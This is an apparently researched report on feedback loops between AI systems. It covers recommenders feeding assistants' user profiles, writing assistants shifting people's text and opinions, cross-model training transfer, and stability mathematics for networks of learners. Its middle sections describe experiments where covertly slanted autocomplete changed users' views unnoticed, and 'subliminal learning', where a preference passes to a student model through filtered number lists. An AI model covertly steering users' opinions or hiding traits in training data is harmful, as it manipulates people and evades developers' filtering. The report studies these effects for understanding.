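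Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users under four standard recommendation methods, a random recommender, and an ideal one that knew everyone's true utilities. The users' tastes never changed, so the recommenders could affect only the record of what they consumed, not what they liked. The study measured the similarity of two users' histories by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' behaviour briefly became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders retrained at every step on behaviour they had influenced, users' behaviour became more alike than their tastes justified, with no benefit to them. The users who lost the most utility tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest neighbour.

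An observational study of purchases on a real music service, by Fleder and colleagues, gives some support for this. As Pedreschi and colleagues describe it, people who received recommendations bought more, and their purchases became more similar. The study cannot rule out other causes, and the simulation depends on its assumptions about how people choose. Neither involved a second AI system.

Confounding also makes a mistaken profile hard to detect. Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on confounded data favour systems that resemble the recommender that influenced the data. If an assistant's developer checked the entry "enjoys cold-water swimming" against what the viewer watched on YouTube over the next month, the entry would probably pass, because the same recommender would still be offering her swimming videos.

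Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record what they recommended alongside what people did, so that analysts can later separate the two. An assistant that has only another company's list of watched videos lacks that record, so it can't count the videos the viewer scrolled past.

### What does an assistant do with the log?

Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature lets it draw on a user's Google data. In most of the errors on Venkatachary's list of the feature's known problems, the assistant misinterprets an accurate record or applies it too widely.

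| Error | Google's example | What the assistant gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Tunnel vision" | A fan of coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops | Applies a real interest where it has little relevance |
| Another person's preferences | A user buys heavy metal tickets for his brother and gets suggestions for nearby concerts | Treats a gift as the buyer's taste |
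| Incorrect assumptions | A user returns the first book in a series and gets a recommendation for the next | Treats a purchase as final |
| Missed life changes | A user gets a suggestion for an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Relies on facts that have since changed |
| Mixed-up timelines | The assistant describes a future application deadline as past | Misplaces an event in time |
| Misread relationships | The assistant takes a mother for a grandmother | Misinterprets ambiguous text |
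| Overlooked corrections | A user says he doesn't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse suggestion a week later | Fails to apply what the user said |

The heavy metal tickets are the closest parallel to the swimming videos. In both cases, the assistant interprets an action as a sign of the person's taste when something else led to it. Google mentions shared household accounts on YouTube as another source of this confusion, so the company knows that a watch history can misrepresent its owner. Google's list does not include interests that YouTube's own recommendations helped to create.

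That kind of mistake would probably be harder to catch than the one about the tickets. The user's email might contain a birthday message to his brother, and he would notice the mistake at once because he had never liked heavy metal. But the viewer did watch the swimming videos, and no one else was using her account. If Gemini suggested a swimming lake, she might find it slightly odd, or she might decide she was more interested in swimming than she had realised.

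Tunnel vision is a different problem because it can exaggerate a correct inference. Suppose the viewer has acquired a mild interest in cold water. An assistant that mentioned one lake among ten possible weekends would represent that interest fairly, but planning the whole weekend around swimming would make it the main criterion. In Google's other examples, an assistant answers a question about socks with only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up, and treats the user as a software engineer in unrelated answers because of an email about a job.

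Such a tendency could make up for a weak influence earlier in the chain. Even if the recommender accounts for only a small part of someone's history, that part could have a disproportionate effect if the assistant retrieves it and builds an answer on it. This is an inference from Google's examples. Google does not report how much of a history must concern a topic before Gemini starts to rely on it.

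The influence could also stop at certain points. Gemini uses personal data for requests that call for personalisation, but not for general questions. Google says that users can correct a mistake by telling the assistant, for example, that they don't eat meat, and that the model is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. A correction may not be enough, as the last row of the table shows, although Google says that the assistant overlooks corrections more often when the wording is ambiguous.

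Google has little reason to invent faults in a new product, so its list is good evidence that these errors occur, but weak evidence of how common or serious they are. Google gave no rates with the examples, and it was already working on the problems when it published them, so the assistant may have improved since. Measuring how often tunnel vision affects answers, and how badly, would require asking the assistant the same questions with and without access to the user's history, and establishing independently what the user actually wanted.

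### Do people's own choices answer the worry?

People who doubt the power of recommenders have a reasonable case. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, presents the counterfactual-bot study as further evidence against the idea that algorithms drive political dysfunction. If people mostly watch what they would have chosen without a recommender, an assistant that treats their watch histories as a record of their preferences will usually be right.

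Other findings support this view. Before the intervention by Yu and colleagues, conservative participants chose videos well to the right of those YouTube recommended to them. The average slant was 0.25 for recommended videos and 0.56 for watched videos. For very conservative participants, the figures were 0.35 and 0.59. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found that many views of political videos began with links on other sites, and that people who watched extreme channels usually subscribed to them.

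A subscription shows that a person made a choice at some point, but an algorithm may have prompted that choice, which weakens the evidence about subscriptions. The experiment on X found that an algorithm can prompt people to follow accounts and that they keep following them. Counting every view from a followed account as the user's own choice would therefore attribute part of the algorithm's influence to the user. No comparable experiment establishes how many YouTube subscriptions began this way.

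The objection is strongest for established interests. Someone who seeks out political videos every day, passing over milder ones, has probably left an accurate record of her taste. The objection is much weaker for people whose choices resemble what the recommender offers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little difference between centrist viewers and bots that followed YouTube's suggestions. Because the two paths were so similar, comparing them can't show whether the recommender had learned what those viewers wanted or they were watching whatever it suggested.

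The experiments provide the least evidence about people like the viewer in the swimming case, who had no strong views on cold water, watched what appeared, and had no reason to resist it. Nearly all of the experimental evidence concerns politics, where people hold firm opinions and recognise material they dislike. A recommender could plausibly have more influence on hobbies and holidays, but that is an untested guess.

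Even if most of a viewing history reflects the user's own choices, the rest can matter. An assistant may store an interest as a short statement, without recording what share of the viewing it is based on. A few dozen recommended videos could be enough to produce such a statement, even if the rest of the history is accurate. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that most of an assistant's picture of a user comes from recommenders, but it does not show that any particular entry is right.

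An assistant's record of someone's interest can be accurate without showing where the interest came from. If a viewer tries swimming in a lake after watching recommended videos and loves it, the assistant was correct to record swimming as an interest, and she may be grateful to both systems, but the recommender's influence on her has still passed to the assistant.

None of the experiments described here measured the whole path from a feed to an assistant's answer. Hosseinmardi, Liu, Yu and their colleagues studied what people or bots watched, and Gauthier and colleagues studied feeds, follows and opinions. Google's examples start from existing records. The 12-point change in viewing from the slanted menus therefore doesn't show how much an assistant's suggestions would change.

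Yu and colleagues' method would be a natural starting point for joining the two halves. Their extension added videos to people's histories at random, so the researchers knew which views did not reflect the person's taste. If participants in a similar experiment also connected YouTube to an assistant, researchers could ask the assistant to plan the participants' weekends and count how often the topic of the added videos appeared.

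## Does AI-assisted writing carry one model's leanings into other models?

The article that the man drafted with model A can carry A's leanings into model B only if A changes what he writes, the text enters B's training data, and B learns the leanings from it. A leaning may be an opinion, a phrase the model often uses, or a habitual tone. Randomised experiments provide good evidence for the first step. Evidence for the second is mostly indirect, and evidence for the third comes from small experiments that trained models on each other's output, with no human writer in between.

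### Do suggestions change what people write and think?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested continuations whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour social media for 508 participants and oppose it for 491.

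The researchers then paid 500 other people to judge the posts sentence by sentence. The control group argued that social media is good for society in 28% of sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

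Paid participants have a reason to accept suggestions to finish quickly, which explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), the assistants shifted the posts of people who spent less than 160 seconds writing by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by a smaller but still substantial 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, so most did not simply let the assistant write for them.

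The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the opposite direction. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked about people's earlier views only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced the answers.

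*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some used an autocomplete tool that favoured the tests, while others read a list of the model's arguments before writing. The autocomplete users ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group, on a five-point scale. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not account for the whole shift.

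In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants with a slanted assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards its position, while the control group did not shift. Warning people about the slant beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

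Around 30% of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. This result is less certain than the main one because these people chose to ignore the suggestions and may have differed from the rest in other ways. If it holds, a model can influence an essay that contains none of the model's text.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) suggest how an assistant's leanings could enter text that people write themselves. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. A suggestion often appeared before the writer had decided what to say next. The writer then read it, considered whether she agreed, and developed the idea in her own words. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay,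 even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Part of this association may instead reflect the writer's influence on the assistant, which bases its suggestions on what she has already typed. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take, each person used it once, and the survey followed soon after. The experiments show that a strongly slanted assistant can change both what people write and their opinions, but they don't show how long the new opinions last.

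### What do ordinary assistants do to a text?

An assistant can have leanings even when nobody has instructed it to take a side. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a neutral autocomplete tool with 60 Indian and 58 American writers. Each wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some saw suggestions of up to ten words as they wrote, and the rest wrote without them. The model's most common suggestions for favourite food included pizza and sushi, and it often suggested Christmas for the festival.

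Participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions, but the tool offered so many that its text made up about 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's. To compare essays, the researchers converted each one into a vector (a list of numbers), as dense retrieval does, and calculated how similar the vectors were, with a score of 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

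That increase could have come from a change in either group's writing, or both, so Agarwal and colleagues compared essays one group wrote with AI to essays the other wrote without it. Using AI brought Indian writers' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unassisted essays, and American writers' essays 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indians' unassisted essays. Both effects are small, but the shift toward American writing was larger.

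The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict a writer's country. Its accuracy was 90.6% for essays written without AI and 83.5% for essays written with it. For the emails alone, where writers had little reason to mention national dishes or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The AI seems to have changed the writers' style as well as their examples, although the email comparison involves only 118 emails.

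*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study with Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In the main experiment, 1,501 adults in the UK wrote a paragraph on each of three political proposals. For each proposal, one of the models wrote a second paragraph from the participant's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it in only 23% of cases, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%.

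Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. Writers seemed more politically extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale when AI was involved, more confident by 7.8 and more optimistic by 9.6, as well as slightly less angry. The changes were largest when the model had only a rating to work from, but they persisted when it rewrote a full paragraph.

These figures describe readers' impressions, not changes in the writers' own views. They still bear on transfer, because a second model also receives only the text. If a hesitant writer publishes a confident paragraph under his own name, the developer who collects it has no record of his hesitation.

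The three models had very similar effects. On 18 of the 20 scales that readers scored from 0 to 100, all three shifted impressions significantly in the same direction, and no two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any scale. The average size of the shift was also nearly identical. If DeepSeek trained on paragraphs that people had written with ChatGPT, it would therefore encounter a tone it already tended to produce. The text might reinforce that tone, but it would be hard to show that DeepSeek had learned it from ChatGPT.

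### How much AI-assisted text reaches other developers?

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, reviewed what developers have disclosed about their training data. Models in the GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba families all used parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and several also shared other sources, such as Wikipedia. One published article can therefore enter several companies' training sets.

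Developers have disclosed less about training data since 2023, but some descriptions are still specific. Meta lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among the training data for Llama 4, along with people's interactions with Meta AI. A post that someone drafted with ChatGPT and published on Facebook would fit that description. Microsoft trained Phi 3 on heavily filtered web pages and text that language models generated for the purpose, so some transfer between models may be deliberate.

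The share of text that is AI-assisted is much harder to estimate. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of content on popular sites such as Quora is now AI-generated, which is an upper figure for particular sites and not an average for the web. They also cite research suggesting that AI-generated media is less common in Reddit's art communities than people have assumed.

Estimates differ partly because the methods count different things:

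| Method | What it can count | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that examines each document | Documents whose wording resembles a model's output | Edited AI text, and human writing that happens to look similar |
| Word frequencies across many documents | A rise in words that models favour, compared with earlier years | Which documents involved AI, and whether it drafted or only polished them |
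| Watermark detection | Text that still contains a signal its developer inserted | Text without a watermark, or with one that editing has removed |
| Logs from a writing tool | Which characters came from accepted suggestions | Writing outside the tool, and ideas that the writer rephrased |
| Surveys of writers | What people remember and are willing to report | Use that people forget or conceal |

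Researchers have applied the word-frequency method to scientific papers and press releases, whose large archives from before ChatGPT serve as a baseline. The method does not need to identify any single text as AI-assisted. If "delve" suddenly becomes several times as common across thousands of abstracts, some of their writers have probably used a model. But the count can miss people who used a model and knew to delete "delve", and it can include people who picked up the word from other papers without using a model.

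Models may also influence the words people speak. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that words ChatGPT favours became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that a model had helped to write, so the rise does not prove that people had absorbed the words. If a developer trained a model on transcripts of the talks, the training data would include the words either way. However, this is only weak evidence that opinions spread in the same way.

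Logs give the most exact figures, but researchers usually have logs only for their own experiments. Agarwal and colleagues counted the characters in each essay that came from accepted suggestions, including whatever remained of a suggestion after the writer edited it. If the tool proposed "is pizza because" and the writer changed "pizza" to "biryani", the other two words would still count as AI text.

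Some people in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment changed their minds without accepting any suggestions. No method in the table would detect their essays, because they wrote every word themselves. A filter that removed all AI-generated text from a training set would keep these essays, along with any influence the model's opinion had on them.

Text can also reach a model without passing through the web. Developers pay people to write example answers for training and to label or compare other material. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that these annotators may give the work to another AI model, or that their own use of AI may influence their judgements. The paper gives no estimate of how often either happens. If an annotator drafts her answers with ChatGPT and sells them to another company, that company buys ChatGPT's phrasing,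 believing it to be human work.

### What does the second model learn?

Jakesch and colleagues suggest that when a model's views enter people's writing, those views become more common in future training data and make later models more opinionated, but their experiment did not test this. No published study appears to have traced an opinion from an assistant through a person's writing into another developer's model.

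Early research on training with AI-generated data mostly did not consider data from another developer's model. For example, in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023) trained each version of an image model entirely on the previous version's output and left mixtures of output from several tools to future work.

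The experiment by Vu and colleagues comes closest to filling this gap. They use the term data-mediated interaction for one model influencing another through text that the second trains on. They started with three copies of OPT-350m, a 350-million-parameter language model from Facebook. They trained each copy on a separate private task: one on science questions, one on school maths problems and one on a different set of school science questions.

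The models then went through 15 generations of training. In each generation, every model completed prompts from its own task, and the researchers pooled the completions. Each model then trained on 12,500 examples drawn from its private data, a public collection of books and the pool. No model had direct access to another's private data.

The mixture depends on α, the share of examples that comes from the pool, and β, the share of the remainder that comes from the model's private data.

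| Source | Share of training examples | Share when α = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's private task | (1 − α)β | 25% |
| Public books | (1 − α)(1 − β) | 25% |
| New output from each of the three models | α/3 | 16.7% each |

The researchers tested values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for both α and β. The models do not interact when α is 0, and they train only on AI-generated text when α is 1. With both α and β at 0.5, the maths model takes a third of its 12,500 examples, or about 4,200, from the two science models.

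After each generation, the researchers measured every model's loss on all the tasks. Loss is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. Without the pool, a model's loss on another model's task was around 3, compared with around 2 for the model that specialised in it. With the pool, the non-specialist model's loss also fell to around 2. This means the probability it typically assigned to each correct word or piece of a word rose from about 5% to about 14%.

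The models therefore benefited from private datasets that they were never directly trained on. But they also became more alike. At α = 0.5, their performance on each task was nearly the same whatever the value of β. When private data remained in the mixture, the two science models also improved each other's performance, since their tasks overlapped.

Vu and colleagues explain the result with a simpler mathematical version, in which each model fits a line to data. A model's expected parameters are then a weighted combination of the estimates that each dataset would give on its own. At first, the maths model gives no weight to the science data. After one exchange it gives them some weight, because the science models' output depends on those data. If every model eventually weights the datasets in the same way, their expected parameters become identical.

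The mathematical version also shows why a little exchange can help while too much is harmful. When α is small or moderate, the exchange spreads information that the other models lack. As α approaches 1, less real data remains to correct the errors in the generated text, and the predicted error rises.

Vu and colleagues' results are good evidence that one model's output can change another model's abilities. They are much weaker evidence about opinions, because the study measured performance on questions with correct answers. A model might learn to solve school maths problems from another model's text without adopting its views on taxation. The researchers raise the possibility that models could converge on certain viewpoints, but leave the question for future work.

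The experiment also made transfer easier than it would be on the web. Each model wrote about its own speciality, so the pool was full of relevant examples, and no human writers edited or rejected any of them. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that new web data would contain human writing as well as AI output. Finally, all three models shared a base model, which models from different developers usually do not.

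### Why does a shared base model matter?

When two models share the same base model, one can pass a leaning to the other through text that does not mention it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) is named after this effect. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not numbers in the required format. After training on the remaining lists, a "student" model from the same base was more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

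A person who read the lists would find nothing about owls. The effect depends on how the student's weights change as it learns to imitate the teacher. Suppose the teacher and student started with the same weights, and a small change to the teacher's weights gave it the preference. Training the student to match the teacher's output, even on unrelated material, tends to move the student's weights in the same general direction as the teacher's moved. Part of that movement can give the student the same preference.

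If the student starts from a different base model, the same change to its weights does not have the same effect. Training can still teach it to produce similar lists of numbers, but there is no reason to expect this to move it toward a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues generally found no transfer when the teacher and student had different base models.

This makes subliminal learning unlikely between, for example, ChatGPT and Gemini, because OpenAI and Google train their own base models. It is more plausible when several companies adapt the same open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Even then, a person who edits an AI draft or develops one of its ideas in their own words could weaken any hidden pattern, whereas the students in the experiments trained on text directly from the teacher.

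If two developers use different base models, a leaning therefore probably has to be visible in the text to pass from one model to the other, as an argument, a choice of examples or a confident tone. In principle, someone could find and remove it. If the models share a base, a developer could remove every sentence about a topic and still pass on the teacher model's attitude to it.

The same finding complicates the result from OPT-350m. The three models exchanged text that was plainly about maths and science, so they could learn from each other without a hidden signal, but their shared base may still have helped. Repeating the experiment with unrelated base models would show how much of the gain and the convergence remains.

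### Does other text dilute a model's leanings?

A model trains on a vast amount of text, so one assistant's leanings might make no noticeable difference. If a fraction s of the texts on a topic shifts by an average of d, the average of all the texts shifts by s × d. Jakesch and colleagues' slanted assistants moved people's posts by an average of 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. If people wrote a tenth of all posts about social media with such an assistant, the overall average would move by only 0.029.

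Two assistants with opposite slants would also partly cancel each other out. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that most assistants people use are less one-sided than those in the experiment. Dilution is therefore a strong argument against any large transfer of an opinion that is found in only one model and concerns a popular topic.

This argument is weaker for obscure topics, because what matters is the assistant's share of the texts on that topic, not its share of the whole web. Millions of people have written about whether social media is harmful, but perhaps only a dozen pages discuss a particular local planning dispute. If the man drafted three of them with model A, the arguments A chose could make up much of what model B learns about the dispute.

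Leanings that several models share do not cancel out. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all made writers seem more confident, so the effect of that habit depends on the share of text that people wrote with any of them. If 40% of the texts on a site were AI-assisted and each seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, the site's average would rise by about 3 points. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because the 40% is an upper estimate for certain websites and the 7.8 points come from a British experiment. Still, it suggests that a shared tone could survive in training data much more easily than a political opinion specific to one company's model.

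The popularity of each assistant also matters. Vu and colleagues cite a market estimate that ChatGPT had 340 million monthly users in January 2025 and Gemini had 80 million. If one company's assistant produces most of the AI text on the web, then most of the AI text that developers collect, including that company, would come from that assistant. The leading company would then influence its competitors' models more than they influence its own.

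Developers can also filter their data, as Microsoft did for Phi 3. Filtering would weaken transfer if it could identify AI-assisted text, but Vu and colleagues point out that watermarks are often easy to remove and that companies would have to share the means of detecting them. A filter that selects for quality might even keep more of the AI-assisted text. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers rated paragraphs written with AI as 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative than those people wrote alone. An automated filter that selected for the same qualities would keep more of the AI-assisted paragraphs. No one has tested this with a real training pipeline.

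After a model has trained on web text, its developer usually fine-tunes it on examples and ratings chosen to produce particular behaviour. Fine-tuning could override a tone the model picked up from the web. But these datasets are much smaller, so a few annotators who relied on the same assistant could have more influence there than the same number of people publishing articles online.

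## When does a circle of systems amplify a push, and when does the push fade?

Even if every link in the swimming case holds, the recommender's first push could disappear within a few weeks or grow until swimming fills the feed. The outcome depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the circle multiplies a push. The push fades if the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A small model with two systems shows where the gain comes from and why two systems that are each stable alone can be unstable together.

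### A model with two systems

Let x be the number of swimming videos the viewer watches in a week. In the model it has three sources:

x = u + pa + qb

Here u is the number she would watch without either system, perhaps because a friend keeps talking about swimming. The recommender pushes the topic with strength a and the assistant with strength b, while p and q measure how strongly she responds to each. At the end of the week both systems learn from what she watched, which sets their pushes for the following week:

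next a = αx

next b = βx

α and β measure how strongly each system reacts to her behaviour. Substituting these into the first equation gives:

next x = u + (pα + qβ)x

The term in brackets is the loop gain, g. The path through the recommender contributes pα and the path through the assistant contributes qβ.

Suppose u is 10 videos a week and g is 0.8. She watches 10 videos in the first week, 18 in the second and 24.4 in the third, approaching 50 a week. In general, if g is between 0 and 1, viewing under a steady push u settles at u/(1 − g). Perdomo and colleagues' toy example gives the same formula for one system, with retraining settling at μ/(1 − ε). If the friend then loses interest and u drops to zero, the viewing shrinks by a fifth each week, and about a tenth of it remains after ten weeks.

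The table gives the amplification, 1/(1 − g), for three pairs of systems.

| Gain through the recommender | Gain through the assistant | Recommender alone | Assistant alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.43 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Grows without limit |

When the systems are weak, their combined effect is only slightly larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the second row, it is much larger. The recommender alone would add 10 videos to the viewer's 10, and the assistant alone about 4, but together they add 40 because each also amplifies the viewing that the other caused. Dividing the 40 between the two systems is a separate problem.

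In the third row the loop gain is 1.1. The viewer goes from 10 videos a week to 21, then 33, then 46, and in the model she reaches 185 by week eleven. Yet a developer who tested either system alone would find that it settled down. The pair can become unstable with no change to the recommender, simply because the viewer starts using an assistant that reads her history.

The gains add because both systems read the same behaviour and both act on it. In the article case, model A could instead learn only from texts that people write with model B, and B only from texts that people write with A. A push from A then has to pass through both models before it returns, so the gains multiply. With gains of 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.3, and the push loses 70% of its strength on every trip. If the same gains were added, they would total 1.1 and the push would keep growing. Predicting whether a push will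 grow or fade therefore requires knowing which data each system learns from, as well as how strong each link is.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the viewer responds to the fortieth swimming video as she did to the first. It leaves out boredom, limits on her time and competition from other topics for places in the feed. It also treats her habits as fixed, although months of swimming videos might change u itself. Finally, it replaces each system's push completely every week, whereas an assistant's memory may persist and a language model may go months between releases. Slower updating alone would not change the level at which behaviour settles, provided the gains are positive and sum to less than 1, but behaviour would take longer to reach that level.

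Nobody has published values of p, q, α and β for a real recommender and a real assistant with the same users. The numbers in the table are therefore calculated from assumed values and don't measure the gain on YouTube or in Gemini. The news experiment by Yu and colleagues showed that extra viewing continued after the researchers' push had stopped, but they followed people for only one more week, too short to show whether it was fading.

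### Two pricing programs on Amazon

Two automated systems formed a complete loop in public in 2011 (the year is from Fortune, 2020). The biologist Michael Eisen describes the case in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his laboratory wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

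Eisen watched the page for the next week and worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath presumably wanted to slightly undercut bordeebook. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, so its price had to cover the purchase.

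The two programs responded only to each other, so their factors multiply. The product is about 1.268, meaning prices rose 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. Ten rounds took bordeebook's price from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At the same rate, climbing back to the peak would take about 51 rounds.

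Either rule would have produced a stable price if the other seller's price had been fixed, with profnath just below bordeebook or bordeebook 27% above profnath. The prices kept rising because neither formula included anything from outside the loop, such as the cost of the book, the price of a used copy or the number of buyers at the asking price. Eisen points out that the programs also lacked a basic check on whether their results made sense.

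This loop is unusual because it was observed and its gain can be measured. It is simpler than the swimming case because the programs followed fixed rules and did not learn. They also responded to each other with no person in between, so the gain did not depend on anyone's willingness to buy the book.

### Proofs for many learners

Researchers have proved more general versions of the result that systems that are stable alone can be unstable together. Narang and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the learners in their framework will converge on a single stable outcome as they retrain. The condition uses a ratio, r, for each learner. This ratio is larger if the learner's data shift a lot when any of the models change, and if its training responds strongly to such shifts. It is smaller if the training problem has a sharply defined best answer, so that a small change in the data barely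 moves it. The condition is met if the squares of the learners' ratios add up to less than 1.

One learner with a ratio of 0.8 passes this test, but two such learners score 1.13 and fail. With ratios of 0.5, three learners pass at 0.87, but a fourth brings the score to exactly 1. These ratios can't be substituted for the gains in the two-system model, because each one already covers a learner's exposure to all the others. Failing the test removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the learners will diverge. Narang and colleagues note that beyond this point a stable outcome may not exist.

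When learners pass the test, each round of retraining reduces their distance from the stable outcome by at least a fixed proportion, which is half for a score of 0.5. The paper extends the guarantee to learners that take small training steps on random samples of data, which is closer to practice, although sampling noise keeps them from settling exactly.

A loop can also swing back and forth. Piliouras and Yu study predictions that push the outcome in the opposite direction. For example, if several apps forecast a jam on a road, drivers avoid it and the jam may not form. In the two-system model, this corresponds to a negative gain. At a gain of −0.5, the viewer's 10 videos become 5, then 7.5, then 6.25, and settle near 6.7. At −1.2, the swings get wider each week.

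In the setting Piliouras and Yu analyse, the parameters are weights that must stay positive and sum to 1, so their swings cannot keep growing. The paper proves that learners converge if they update cautiously enough for their combined influence on the outcome. If that influence is too large, the system can become chaotic in the mathematical sense that, for many pairs of starting points, the two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. For any fixed speed of learning, adding enough learners can produce this. Simulations in the paper show both convergence and chaos, including when the learners have only noisy data. With this kind of over-correction, unlike in the swimming case, an observer would see a person's apparent interests jump around for no evident reason, and could easily blame the person.

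### Models that train on each other's output

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) contains the result closest to the article case. It studies a network of any number of generative models, each of which retrains on a mixture of its own real data and synthetic data from the network. In the matrix W, the entry w_ij is the probability that a synthetic example in model i's training data came from model j, so each row sums to 1.

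Each model also has an amplification factor, β_i, which measures how strongly retraining magnifies a disturbance that arrives in its synthetic data. This β is a list with one number for each model and has nothing to do with the β of the two-system model. The factor rises with the amount of synthetic data and with the model's sensitivity to changes in the models it learns from. It falls if the real data pin the model's parameters down firmly. Multiplying each row of W by the corresponding factor gives a new matrix:

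D = diag(β)W

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix D is an upper bound on how much of a disturbance in model j can reach model i in one round. The spectral radius of D, written ρ(D), is the factor by which a disturbance passing through D repeatedly would eventually grow or shrink per round. Wei and colleagues prove that if ρ(D) is below 1, models that start close enough to a resting point will return to it. The proof assumes that a resting point exists and that some regularity conditions hold around it. The condition on ρ(D) is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with ρ(D) above 1 might still be stable.

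The paper also defines a gain for each cycle in the network, meaning a closed path that visits no model twice. The gain is the geometric mean of the entries of D along the cycle, or the average amplification per step, so a long cycle has the same gain as a short one if their steps are equally strong. ρ(D) is at least as large as the largest cycle gain, so a single cycle with a gain of 1 or more breaks the condition.

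The reverse does not hold, as the two-system model with gains of 0.6 and 0.5 shows. It contains three cycles: the recommender acting on its own data, the assistant acting on its own data, and a longer cycle through both systems. Their gains are 0.6, 0.5 and about 0.55 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.5). All are well below 1, but the spectral radius is 1.1 because a push can switch between cycles and its effects along all of them add up. Checking each cycle separately could therefore miss that the two systems together amplify a push.

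Wei and colleagues first tested the theory on a network of four simple units whose behaviour they could calculate exactly. One unit was 1.8 times as sensitive as the others. The table gives the results for a training mixture that was half synthetic. The convergence factor is the proportion of a disturbance that remains after each round, once the pattern has settled. The last column gives the synthetic share at which the network actually loses stability.

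| Network | Largest cycle gain | ρ(D) | Convergence factor | Synthetic share at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated units | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 55.6% |
| Ring with weak links | 0.450 | 0.700 | 0.606 | 82.5% |
| Ring with strong links | 0.604 | 0.674 | 0.582 | 86.0% |
| All units connected | 0.225 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 83.3% |

ρ(D) never falls below the true factor, as the theorem requires, but in the fully connected network it is much too pessimistic. The largest cycle gain there is even less informative, at 0.225 against a true factor of 0.600. The paper describes ρ(D) as governed mainly by the strongest cycle, and this row is a clear exception.

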